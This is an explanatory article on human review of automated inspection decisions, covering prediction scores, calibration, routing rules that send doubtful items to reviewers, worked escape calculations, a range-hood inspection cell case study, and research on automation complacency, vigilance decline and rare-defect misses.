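# Human review of automated inspection decisions: dashboards, prediction scores and automation complacency

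## What does a person do when a machine does the inspecting?

In automated inspection, cameras or other sensors record an item, and software called the inspection model decides whether the item is acceptable. Factories inspect circuit boards and kitchen appliances this way, airports inspect baggage, railways inspect passing trains and drug makers inspect vials. In many of these systems, a person called the reviewer sees the model's decision on a screen and can confirm or overrule it. This review is often the last check before the item moves on.

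Inspection means comparing an item with its specification by measuring it, testing it or looking at it. An item that fails can be reworked, replaced or scrapped, according to *Smart In-Process Inspection in Human–Cyber–Physical Manufacturing Systems* (2024). An inspection model takes over much of the looking. The person's remaining work depends on easily overlooked details of the set-up, above all which items reach the reviewer's screen.

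### From the camera to the decision

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a study of how people understand automated inspection displays, describes a display for inspecting a printed circuit board. A camera photographs the board, and a model gives it a quality score between 0 and 100. The system rejects every board that scores below 90, a threshold that people choose and could have set at 85 or 95 with the same camera and model. Two boards that score 89 and 91 may be almost identical, but the system flags the first as a suspected defect and passes the second as acceptable.

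The screen shows the photograph with a heatmap over it. Yellow marks the regions that strongly influenced the score and blue marks those that had little effect, so the yellow patches are roughly where this board differs from a faultless reference board. The heatmap does not identify the type of defect or its cause, so the reviewer still has to work out whether a yellow patch over a solder joint is a bad joint, a speck of dust or a reflection.

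Some screens instead show the model's confidence in its verdict. A 95 beside the word "defective" counts against the part, whereas a 95 on the circuit-board scale counts in its favor. Neither number is necessarily a probability. Someone has to check the model's calibration by measuring whether 95 of every 100 items scored 95% turn out as predicted. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) proposes a system for surface defects that also uses fixed rules to turn the model's confidence and the defect's severity into a recommended action.

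A typical inspection screen has most of these elements: the item's image, sometimes a reference image, a score, a highlight, buttons to accept or reject, and a separate page of trend charts. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) describes such an interface, designed after two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers. Its detail view puts the image, infrared scan or video clip in the middle, with the predicted label and its uncertainty, and lets the reviewer correct the label and add a note. Its overview shows how many items the system has inspected across the whole line, how results have changed over time, and which alerts need attention. The timeline would also include reviewers' corrections, so that a cluster of overrides on one afternoon would be visible. The interface is a design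 concept that the researchers had yet to prototype and test.

The reviewer then presses a button, and the board goes on down the line or back to the repair bench.

### Correct verdicts, false alarms, misses and escapes

A model can flag or pass an item, and the item can be defective or good, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows how many items have each outcome in a hypothetical batch of 1,000, 20 of them defective, when the model flags 90% of the defective items and 5% of the good ones.

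| | Truly defective (20) | Truly good (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the item | Correct flag: 18 | False alarm: 49 |
| Model passes the item | Miss: 2 | Correct pass: 931 |

In this example, prevalence (the share of inspected items that are defective) is 2%, and the model's detection rate (the share of defective items it catches) is 90%. Yet most of what a reviewer sees is false alarms, because only 18 of the 67 flagged items are defective. The model's positive predictive value (PPV, the share of flagged items that are defective) is therefore 27%. If the factory improves its process until only 2 items in 1,000 are defective, PPV falls to about 3.5% even though the model performs as well as before, and the reviewer dismisses about 28 false alarms for every real defect.

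Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, shows little of this. The model in the table is 95% accurate, but a model that passed every item would be 98% accurate. *AI Quality Vision*, a trade-press article in Automotive Manufacturing Solutions, cites a January 2026 survey of more than fifty studies. The survey found accuracy above 95% in live production, but nobody can work out from that figure how many defects got through.

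A defective item that gets past both the model and the reviewer is an escape. If the reviewer in the example sees only the 67 flagged items and wrongly clears 3 of the 18 real defects, 5 of the 20 defective items escape, the 2 that the model missed and the 3 that the reviewer cleared. The pair has a detection rate of 75%, lower than the model alone.

### Confirming flags, checking everything, or watching

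The last calculation assumed that the model passes most items without human review and a person decides about the ones it flags. The reviewer can keep good items from being scrapped, which may be worth a lot of money. But the reviewer never sees the defects the model misses, so even a careful reviewer cannot raise the detection rate above the model's.

EU-OSHA's *Artificial Intelligence-Based System for Product Inspection in Manufacturing (ID3)*, a case study by the European Union's agency for safety and health at work, describes a system at a German plant that makes industrial switchgear. An older automatic check looks for faults in solder points. When it flags one, an AI model estimates from X-ray images and earlier data whether the fault is real. A worker tests the part by hand only if the model rates the fault as likely to be real. Workers told the interviewers that they spent less time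 at the screen and had a lighter load. The account rests on at most five interviews, but the benefit is plausible because each false alarm used to require a long manual test. The risk is that the model will misclassify a real fault as a false alarm, and a part that the older check had correctly flagged will go out without a manual test.

In other places the reviewer examines every item and treats the model's output as advice. In baggage screening, for example, software can help search the X-ray image while a screener decides about the bag. A reviewer who sees everything can catch what the model missed. Reviewing every item takes staff time, however, and it adds protection only as long as the reviewer really looks at the items the model has passed.

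The system may also pass and reject items by itself while a person watches over it. In the scheme that Oppermann and colleagues propose, the person responds to alerts and spot-checks individual results. See, Drury and colleagues warn in *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* that an active inspection task may then become passive supervision, and that the lapses of attention caused by long watching may get worse.

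Researchers use two terms for the ways human review weakens. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated verdict replace one's own examination of the evidence, as when a reviewer looks straight at a scratch but clears the part because the model passed it. Automation complacency is reduced checking of an automated system, usually one that has been reliable, as when a reviewer stops looking closely at passed parts. Complacency can also gradually turn a station where the rules tell the reviewer to check every item into one where the reviewer only confirms flags, without anyone having decided on the change.

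### Why keep a person at all?

A person may still have to judge ambiguous units, partly because models learn from examples and a good factory produces few defects to learn from. In *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026) generate artificial pictures of defects to fill the gap, but their classifier still passes ambiguous units to a person. They note that the two kinds of error have unequal costs, because rejecting a good product wastes it, while accepting a bad one may send a defect further down the production process. Their results are preliminary.

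Images can also stop resembling those the model learned from when a lamp ages, a supplier alters a surface finish, or a new product variant arrives. *RobustDefect-LLM* tests its classifier on deliberately degraded images and uses the classifier's confidence to decide what needs review, but states that this does not guarantee robustness. A person can often tell a reflection from a defect without retraining.

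Somebody has to answer for shipping or scrapping a part, and designers often reserve that decision for a person. The software in *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026) leaves the final decision to accept or reject with the inspector. At the time of the paper, inspectors had only begun trying the software, and its developers had not yet measured its effect on inspection time or consistency.

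Human inspectors still make many mistakes. On very simple accept-or-reject tasks, their error rate can be as low as one in a thousand. Most inspection tasks are far more complex, and See and colleagues put the typical error rate for these at 20% to 30%, with inspectors missing defects much more often than they reject good items. See and colleagues also cite a detection rate of only around 50% in liquid penetrant testing, where inspectors look for dye that has seeped into surface cracks.

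In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 trained inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts, against an industry average of 80%, but also rejected 35% of the good ones, far more than is normal in visual inspection. In the invented batch of 1,000, those rates would mean 17 of the 20 defects caught and 343 good items thrown out, though inspectors who met so few defects might well behave differently. Using the inspectors' own confidence ratings to decide which parts should get another inspection was not an effective or efficient way to raise overall accuracy.

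Choosing better inspectors has not solved the problem either. Ann Speed's team ran seven studies with more than 1,000 US airport screeners and found large differences between individuals. No test or group of tests the team tried explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

Inspection has two difficult parts, searching the item and deciding about whatever turns up, and people do worse at the search. The best argument for combining people with machines is therefore that the machine can search and the person can decide. Colin Drury recalls a 1983 study in which neither unaided people nor full automation proved effective, and a 1993 study in which combinations of people, sensors and computers usually did better than any of them alone. Models have improved greatly since then, so the 1983 finding on full automation may no longer hold. But dividing the work this way still has a drawback,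 because a person who no longer searches can decide only about what the machine has found.

### The Silverline cell

Silverline, a kitchen-appliance manufacturer in Turkey, was a test site for AI-PRISM, an EU-funded research project that develops robots to work alongside people. Before the project changed anything, three operators worked at the final station for range hoods, one on the electrical grounding test, one on visual inspection and one on labelling. Researchers put eye-tracking glasses on them for AI-PRISM's *Task Analysis for Benchmarking and Design Requirements (I)* (2023). The visual inspector looked for scratches and dents inside and outside the hood, spent longest on the top, and also felt for faults by hand, particularly along the edges. The operator at the grounding test also spent much time looking over the top. The researchers treated this as duplicated work that the factory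 might cut, but it also gave the top of the hood a second visual check, whether or not anyone intended it.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that replaced this. A robot arm moves a camera and a ring of lights along the glass and metal surfaces of each hood. An inspection model classifies regions of the image as defective or acceptable. The result appears on the operator's screen about half a second after the camera takes a picture, with an audible alert if the model has found a defect. A second robot tests the hood's functions, while a microphone and an electrical tester collect more data. A dashboard shows the measurements in tables, charts and trend plots. The operator still has the authority to accept or reject.

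The time to check one hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the number of operators at the station from three to one. On a standard workload questionnaire, operators reported significantly lower mental demand (p = 0.005), though Ünal and colleagues do not state how many took part. Eye tracking showed an 82% drop in how much the operators looked at the product, which the researchers interpreted as a lighter visual workload. Scores for readiness to use technology were somewhat lower with the new cell than with manual work (2.88 against 3.18). Several operators said in interviews that they felt less directly engaged, and they were cautious about leaving quality decisions to the AI.

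The defect detector was about 85% accurate. Most of its errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the lit icons on the control panel resembled surface defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this good enough for a pilot because the operator visually checks every flagged region. That check can correct false alarms but not misses, and the accuracy figure doesn't show how many defects the detector missed. Suppose the figure refers to whole hoods, and 20 hoods in 1,000 are defective. The detector then makes 150 errors. If all of them are false alarms, it catches every defective hood, but if 10 are misses, it overlooks half of the defective hoods even though most of its errors are still false alarms.

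Under AI-PRISM's original plan, *Use cases scenarios and requirements analysis (I)*, hoods that the AI approved would continue down the line and only the others would go to a person. The planners expected this to reduce the operator's mental load and prevent errors. Under that rule, any defect missed at the visual check is likely to escape unless somebody happens to notice it while packing the cable or bagging the hood. The cell as built may be less strict, since Ünal and colleagues mention a manual inspection step in which the operator verifies the flags. Perhaps the operator still looks over the whole hood at that point.

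The eye-tracking result could help to settle this, but the paper reports it in two different ways. In the main text, operators looked at the product 82% fewer times, but in the abstract and results table, their viewing time fell by 82%. Fewer looks could still mean thorough checking, because one long look might replace five glances. An 82% fall in viewing time is much harder to reconcile with thorough checking, since someone who used to look at a hood for 50 seconds would now look for 9. A lighter workload and complacency would both reduce looking, so the eye-tracking data cannot show which was responsible. It is also unclear whether the camera covers everything the inspector used to check, because it cannot check an edge by touch.

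The operators' own detection rate would show which of the two readings is right, but Ünal and colleagues do not report it for the three-person station or the new cell. They also give no miss rate for the detector and no escape rate for the operator and detector together. The project had not set out to collect these numbers. The targets in the AI-PRISM plan concern efficiency, production time, cost, capacity, mental load and unnecessary walking, and the published summary of AI-PRISM's final assessment names workload, acceptance, cycle time, productivity and cost. To find out whether more dented hoods now leave the factory, the researchers would have needed to send a batch of hoods with known defects once past the three operators and once through the new cell.

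## What does a prediction score mean, and which items should it send to a person?

Many inspection systems use the model's prediction score to decide whether a person reviews an item. This saves work safely only if the model's errors occur mostly on items with uncertain scores. Sometimes they do, but the way scores are calculated doesn't guarantee it, and some of the worst errors come with high-confidence scores.

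### How a classifier arrives at 81%

A classifier is a model that sorts images into classes somebody has defined in advance, such as scratch, dent and acceptable. Its last step produces one raw number per class, which is higher the better the image fits that class. Most classifiers convert the raw numbers into percentages with a formula called softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

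Here z_k is the raw number for class k, K is the number of classes, and p_k is class k's share. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the shares add up to one. The score on the reviewer's screen is usually the largest share.

The steel classifier in *RobustDefect-LLM* has six classes, all of them defects. Suppose it produces the raw numbers 4, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 for an image. Softmax divides the exponential of each number by the sum of all six exponentials. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 67.7, so the top class gets 54.6/67.7, or 81%. If all six raw numbers were ten lower, the top class would still get 81%, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. An image that fits every class badly can therefore score as high as one that fits its class well.

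Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, point out that the classifier has to divide 100% among its classes, even when none of them fits well. The six-class model would label a photograph of a faultless steel sheet as a defect, because it has only defect labels.

### Distance from normal

Factories with few pictures of defects often use an anomaly detector instead, which learns only from good items. *ShiftSplit-AD* (Muhamath, 2026) uses a typical one, which divides each photograph into 256 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. For every patch of a new image, the detector finds the most similar patch in a stored collection from good items and measures the distance between the two. The anomaly score is the average of the five largest distances. A high score means some part of the image looks unlike anything in the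 collection. The cause could be a crack, a reflection or a drop of water.

Such distances have no natural unit or upper limit. Engineers often rescale them to run from 0 to 1, which makes them look like probabilities. *Efficient Patch-Based Anomaly Detection Fused with Diffusion Driven Generative Modeling* does this for semiconductor wafers.

In that 2026 paper, a rescaled score of 0 corresponds to a typical good wafer and 1 to a clearly defective one. According to the paper, these scores "are not probabilities", so a score of 0.9 places a wafer near the defective end of the scale but does not mean it has a 90% chance of being defective.

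Someone therefore has to choose the threshold from data. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (Deng, 2026) describes a way to do this using only the scores of good items. In the simplest version, the threshold is the highest score among m good items. Suppose an engineer wants to be 95% sure that no more than 1% of future good items will exceed it. The threshold will be too low if all m items come from the lowest-scoring 99% of good items, which has a probability of 0.99^m. That probability first drops below 5% at m = 299, so the engineer needs at least 299 good items. With 150, the lowest false-alarm rate the engineer can promise with the same confidence is 1.98%.

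A factory can learn little about how many defects a detector will miss from its false-alarm limit, or from a supplier's figure for how well it ranks defective images above good ones. In one of Deng's tests, the detector scored a defective image higher than a good one about 97% of the time, which is excellent. Yet at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 10%, it flagged only 71% of the small point defects on average, with a range of 46% to 88% depending on which good images were used in the set-up.

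### Checking scores against outcomes

A calibrated model's scores match its outcomes at every level of confidence. To measure how far a model falls short of this, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort its predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

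ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc_m is the share of predictions in the bin that are correct, and conf_m is their average score. *RobustDefect-LLM* reports n_m, acc_m and conf_m for 270 test images in three score ranges. That is enough for a rough calculation, though researchers normally use more bins of equal width.

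| Score | Images | Average score | Correct | Gap (points) | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 14 | 50.6% | 85.7% | 35.1 | 1.8 |
| 60% to below 90% | 223 | 79.9% | 100% | 20.1 | 16.6 |
| 90% and above | 33 | 93.1% | 100% | 6.9 | 0.8 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, about 19 points. The model is underconfident because its scores average 80%, but 99% of its labels are right. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 tended to be overconfident, with scores higher than their accuracy. One reason was that after a network classified nearly all its training images correctly, training could still reduce the quantity it minimizes by raising the network's confidence.

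A common fix, temperature scaling, divides all the raw numbers by one constant before softmax. Engineers choose the constant using images they kept out of training. In the six-class example, dividing by 2 lowers the score from 81% to 50%, and dividing by 0.5 raises it to 98%. The top class stays the same, so accuracy does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. But if the system sends images scoring below 90% to a person, it would send this image when the constant is 2 and not when it is 0.5.

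Recalibration can work well on familiar images. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports that it reduced ECE by 54% to 77% in six tests on medical images. It did not make the models better at telling the classes apart, which routing also requires. If 0.5% of the parts on a line are defective, a model that passes every part with a score of 99.5% has an ECE of zero but catches no defects. Because every part gets the same score, no threshold can pick out the ones that need a person.

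### When the light, the product or the defect changes

Calibration holds only for images like those used to measure it. Muhamath set a detector's threshold to flag 5% of good bottles. When random noise was added to the pictures, the detector flagged every good bottle. A modified score brought the rate back to 5%, but on four other products the same modification made the detector worse at separating good items from defective ones.

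Some changes do less damage. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) compares a recent detector's results under different lighting. For one version of the detector, overexposure barely changed the ranking of good and defective images, while another lighting condition lowered the ranking score by nearly 7 percentage points. A factory can't easily predict how new lamps will affect its detector, so it needs to test the threshold again after replacing them.

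The steel classifier's accuracy fell from 99% to 88% on images with mild blur, noise and brightness changes, and to below 40% when the degradation was stronger. *RobustDefect-LLM* gives no prediction scores for these images, so the results do not show how many of the errors would have gone to a person.

Unlike a sudden flood of false alarms, errors on unfamiliar products and defects can go unnoticed, because the picture is sharp and the score stays high. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained classifiers on some varieties of each category and tested them on others. In a test with 26 categories of mostly man-made objects, one widely used network was right on 84% of images of familiar varieties and 45% of images of unfamiliar ones. Its average score fell much less, from 88% to 72%.

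Su and colleagues then degraded images of familiar varieties until accuracy fell as much as it had on unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four image collections, the score fell by 17 points on the degraded images but only 10 on the unfamiliar varieties. Recalibrating on familiar images narrowed the calibration gap but did not close it. These were everyday photographs, so the effect could be quite different in size on a production line, but a new product variant or a new form of crack poses the same kind of problem.

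Items from unknown classes can also score highly. *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026) tested classifiers on three collections of plankton images. The classifiers were right on 96% to 98% of images from classes they had learned, but between 28% and 50% of images from classes they had not learned scored above 90%. Better image features do not necessarily solve this. In Chen and colleagues' test on aircraft types, a stronger network recognized many more of the known types but also wrongly accepted a larger share of the high-scoring unknown ones.

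Suppose a press shop trains its model on scratches and dents, and then a worn tool starts to leave hairline cracks. The model may score a cracked part as 97% acceptable. If people review only the parts with low scores, they will never see this one, even if the shop raises the review threshold from 90% to 95%. Their corrections will not include cracked parts either, so retraining on those corrections will not help the model detect cracks.

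### Sending the doubtful middle to a person

A factory can have people review only flagged items, every item, or items whose scores fall in a middle band. The middle-band rule, unlike the other two, takes account of how far a score lies from the threshold. It uses two thresholds instead of one. The system rejects items with clearly defective scores, passes those with clearly acceptable scores, and sends the rest to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes choosing the thresholds as balancing the cost of errors against the cost of extra tests.

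A system can also divide the band further. In *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), the system labels a wafer automatically when one defect class is reliable enough. If the doubt is between two classes that look alike, it shows both as alternatives. It sends the remaining wafers for human review.

Selective prediction can find errors efficiently. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, gave a classifier an additional output for abstaining and tested it on 266,170 reports about medical devices. When it abstained on 10% of the reports, the error rate on the rest fell by 48%. The abstained reports therefore contained slightly more than half of all the errors, so a reviewer who read only those reports would have had the chance to correct about half of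 the mistakes, while the rest went unreviewed. The data were written reports rather than inspection images, and Butt and colleagues did not test how human reviewers would handle the abstained cases.

The threshold in *RobustDefect-LLM* saves reviewers far less work. The system sends an image to a person if the top score is below 90%, or if the top two classes are less than 10 points apart. It sent 237 of the 270 test images to a person, including both of the model's errors and 235 images it had labelled correctly. The second rule added no images and could not have, because when one class has at least 90%, the next has at most 10%, so they are at least 80 points apart.

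Two errors are far too few to choose a threshold from. In hindsight, a threshold of 60% would have caught both by sending only 14 images to a person, but even 256 correct automatic labels are compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. The test also could not measure how many defective parts the model would pass as good, because every image contained a defect and the model only had to name it. Under the system's own rules, one of the two mislabeled parts would have gone to rework either way, and the other, which was lightly scratched, would have been reworked instead of accepted.

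A threshold that suits one model may not suit the next version of it. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compared eight configurations of one language model that sorted parliamentary questions by topic. All eight were between 68% and 70% accurate, but a rule that flagged every output scoring below 0.99 would have sent people between 0.9% and 41% of the outputs, depending on the configuration. The lowest figure came from a configuration that wrote out its reasoning before answering, and its score may not have reflected the final answer. An inspection model works differently, but after an update it still makes sense to count how many items the old threshold sends to people and check which errors are among them.

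### Counting the escapes

The effect of a routing rule on escapes follows from a short calculation. Suppose a factory inspects N parts, of which a share p is defective, and the model's detection rate is Se. The model then misses N·p·(1 − Se) defective parts and flags N·p·Se. Let h_pass be the chance that the reviewer catches a defect the model has missed, and h_flag the chance that the reviewer upholds a correct flag. A defective part escapes if the model misses it and the reviewer does too, or if the model flags it and the reviewer wrongly clears it:

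escapes = N·p·[(1 − Se)(1 − h_pass) + Se(1 − h_flag)]

In an invented example, a factory inspects 100,000 parts with a defect prevalence of 0.5%, using a model with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. Of the 500 defective parts, the model flags 475 and misses 25. It also flags 1,990 good parts, which makes 2,465 flags with a PPV of about 19%. If the factory rejected every flagged part without review, 25 defective parts would escape.

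If a person reviews the flags and upholds 90% of the correct ones, they wrongly clear 47.5 defective parts on average. They never see the 25 that the model missed, because h_pass is zero under this rule. The total is 72.5 escapes, almost three times as many as without the reviewer.

If the reviewer correctly clears 95% of the false alarms, the factory avoids scrapping about 1,890 good parts, roughly 40 for every additional defective part it ships. That trade-off may be good for cosmetic scratches on a kitchen appliance, but it would be terrible for cracks in a brake part.

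Reviewing every part lets a person catch defective parts that the model missed. Escapes fall to 52.5 if the reviewer catches 80% of those misses, and to 67.5 if the reviewer catches only 20%. But a person then has to look at 100,000 parts instead of 2,465. Reviewers also reject good parts by mistake. If they rejected 1% of the good parts that the model had passed, the factory would lose another 975 good parts.

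Knowing how detection and false alarms change together helps in estimating the effect of a middle band. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes the standard model from signal detection theory, in which the evidence for good and for defective items follows two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but raises more false alarms. Under this assumption, the inspection model in the example could also detect 98% of defects with 5% false alarms, or 80% with about 0.2%.

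With these two settings as the edges of the band, the system automatically rejects 400 defective parts and about 210 good ones, and automatically passes 10 defective parts. A person reviews the remaining 90 defective parts along with about 4,760 good ones. If the reviewer catches only 70% of these defects because the cases are difficult, 27 defective parts get through. Adding the 10 that passed automatically brings the total to 37.

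| Routing rule | Parts a person sees | Escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Reject every flag, no review | 0 | 25 |
| Review flags only | 2,465 | 72.5 |
| Review everything, h_pass 80% | 100,000 | 52.5 |
| Review everything, h_pass 20% | 100,000 | 67.5 |
| Review the middle band | about 4,850 | 37 |

The middle band does well partly because the 400 obvious defects are rejected without review, so nobody can wrongly clear them. If reviewers would have upheld nearly all of those flags anyway, the advantage over the other rules is smaller. The calculation also assumes that the scores are still as reliable as they were when the thresholds were set. If a worn tool produces 50 cracked parts that all score as clearly acceptable, all 50 escape under the middle-band rule, while a reviewer who sees every part still has a chance to catch them.

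Reviewing unflagged cases also helped in a simulation from a different field. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) models reviews of US food-benefit payments. When the simulated AI flagged 60% of the detectable errors instead of 80%, 17 jurisdictions reached the error-reduction target if people reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 reached it if people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases.

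The formula also gives the point at which review starts to reduce escapes below the model's own level. The misses that the reviewer recovers have to outnumber the correct flags that the reviewer wrongly clears:

(1 − Se)·h_pass > Se·(1 − h_flag)

In the example, a reviewer who catches 80% of the misses (h_pass) recovers 20 parts, so h_flag has to exceed about 96%. If h_pass is 20%, the reviewer recovers 5 parts and h_flag has to exceed about 99%. A better model makes the condition harder to meet. At a detection rate of 99%, it leaves only 5 misses to recover and 495 correct flags that a reviewer might clear by mistake.

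Raising h_flag by one percentage point saves 4.75 parts, while raising h_pass by one point saves 0.25. Telling reviewers to be stricter might raise h_flag, but they would also reject more good parts. It will probably do less for h_pass. When Sterchi and colleagues had 31 airport screeners apply a stricter standard to X-ray images, eye tracking indicated that the instruction changed how they judged what they saw, not how well they searched. Reviewers checking a flag often have a highlight showing where to look, but to catch a defect the system missed, they have to find it themselves.

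Both chances can also change with what the screen shows, including the score itself, and h_pass stays unknown unless somebody audits passed items.

### When both see the same poor image

In the formula, h_pass applies only to defects that the model has missed. These tend to be harder to catch than the rest, so a reviewer who catches 80% of defects overall will probably have an h_pass below 80%. For example, if glare covers a scratch or the camera is slightly out of focus, the reviewer sees the same poor image as the model.

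Studies outside manufacturing have measured how much the errors of people and models overlap. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models judged whether images were real or synthetic. Whether they were right on the same images correlated at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model, and at 0.66 to 0.84 between two models. *LAION-C* (2025) used a different measure, on which 0 means that errors coincide no more than by chance and 1 means that they coincide completely. It found values of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and vision models on distorted images. A person is therefore a more independent check than a second, similar model, but will still make some of the same errors as the first.

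Even a weak correlation between the model's errors and the reviewer's matters a lot when misses are rare. Suppose the model catches 95% of defects and the reviewer 80%. If their errors were independent, both would miss 5% × 20% = 1% of the defects, or 5 of the 500 in the example. A correlation of 0.3 adds 0.3 × √(0.95 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.20), or about 2.6 percentage points, so both now miss 3.6%, or 18 parts. The reviewer then catches only 7 of the model's 25 misses, an h_pass of about 28%, which is close to the pessimistic case in the table. The 0.3 comes from a very different task, so 28% is not an estimate for a real factory, but it shows how much a reviewer's overall detection rate can overstate the share of the model's misses they catch.

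Some images seem too difficult for almost any observer to classify correctly from the image alone. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) tested several models on photographs of skin lesions and found 823 images that all of them misclassified. If the errors had been spread randomly across the images, all the models would have misclassified between 0 and about 3 of the same images. The models may have shared weaknesses from similar training, or the photographs may have lacked the information needed for a diagnosis. If the information was missing, looking at the same photograph again would add little.

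Stricter model settings can also leave reviewers with errors that are harder to detect. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) examined face recognition, where a false positive is a match between two different people. Stricter settings produced fewer false positives, but people found the remaining ones harder to detect. At the strictest setting, untrained reviewers still caught about 80% of them. Their success also varied between algorithms with similar error rates, so a factory that compares two inspection models by accuracy alone could choose the one whose mistakes are harder for its reviewers to catch.

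Reviewers have a better chance if they can get information the model did not have. They might take a second picture with the light from another side, pick up the part and turn it, or feel along its edges as the visual inspector at Silverline did.

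## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Turning a part over or feeling along its edge helps only if the reviewer keeps doing it. People tend to check less, or see less when they check, once a machine has been right for a long time. Two causes also affect people who work without a machine: attention declines during a long watch, and people often miss things that seldom appear. A third cause is that people who trust an automated system turn their attention to something else.

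All three can let the same defect escape. Suppose a reviewer sees every part, and the model has wrongly passed a housing with a hairline crack. After 50 minutes at the screen, the reviewer's attention may lapse just as that housing appears. A fresh reviewer may be so used to good housings that they stop searching the image before they reach the crack. Or the reviewer may be filling in a form for another job because the model's passes have been right all week. A short break might prevent the lapse in attention, but it would not stop the reviewer from doing other work during the review.

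### Attention declines during a long watch

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British air force radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of the job, in which a pointer moved in regular steps like a clock hand and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched for these jumps for two hours. Their detection rate fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*.

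Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but researchers still disagree about its cause after more than 75 years of study. Observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, or they may just become more reluctant to report one.

The difference matters to a factory. Suppose a reviewer starts the shift catching 80% of defects and wrongly rejecting 5% of good parts. In the bell-curve model of signal detection theory, a reviewer who only becomes more reluctant to reject might end up catching 63% of defects and wrongly rejecting 1.6% of good parts. One who becomes worse at telling defective parts from good ones might also catch 63% of defects but still reject 5% of good parts. Telling the reluctant reviewer to be stricter restores the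 original performance, but the other reviewer can recover the lost detections only by rejecting more good parts.

One study that Hemmerich and colleagues review found both changes and more lapses of attention. Later studies with the same method confirmed only the reluctance and the lapses. Much of the decline may therefore have little to do with eyesight, and motivation may matter more than people once assumed.

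Mackworth's curve probably fits some review jobs better than others. A double jump lasts only a moment, and an observer who misses it cannot look again. Someone watching parts move past on a belt is in a similar position. A reviewer whose image stays on the screen until they press a button can look again, although a lapse in attention may keep them from noticing that they need to.

### Rare defects are easier to miss

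In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search images for a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Other researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with baggage X-rays and mammograms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible too, and that the effect is hard to reduce.

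Eye tracking shows how these misses happen. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on baggage screening, distinguishes targets that a screener never looks at directly from targets that a screener looks at but doesn't recognize. Both kinds of miss are more common when targets are rare. Similarly, a reviewer may never look at the crack in the housing, or may look at it and take it for a harmless mark. Some misses are hasty key presses, which people can catch if they are able to correct their last answer.

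An inspection model makes defects rarer for anyone who checks the parts it passes. In the earlier example of a factory with 500 defects in 100,000 parts, a model that catches 95% of them passes 97,535 parts, of which only 25 are defective. Prevalence falls from 0.5% on the whole line to about 0.026% among the passed parts, and a model that caught more defects would lower it further. An experiment that tested prevalence only down to 1% can't establish the miss rate at 0.026%, but there is little reason to expect it to be below 30%. People who review only flagged parts have less of this problem, since about 19% of those parts are defective.

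The rarity of each type of defect seems to matter as well as the overall defect rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice recognizing the rare items, which may explain part of the gap. Similarly, a factory reviewer may see dents every day but a hairline crack only twice a year.

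A recent experiment suggests that the rare-target effect is more like Mackworth's problem than it appears. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times on their own computers. The T appeared in 10% of searches for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect, which surprised the researchers.

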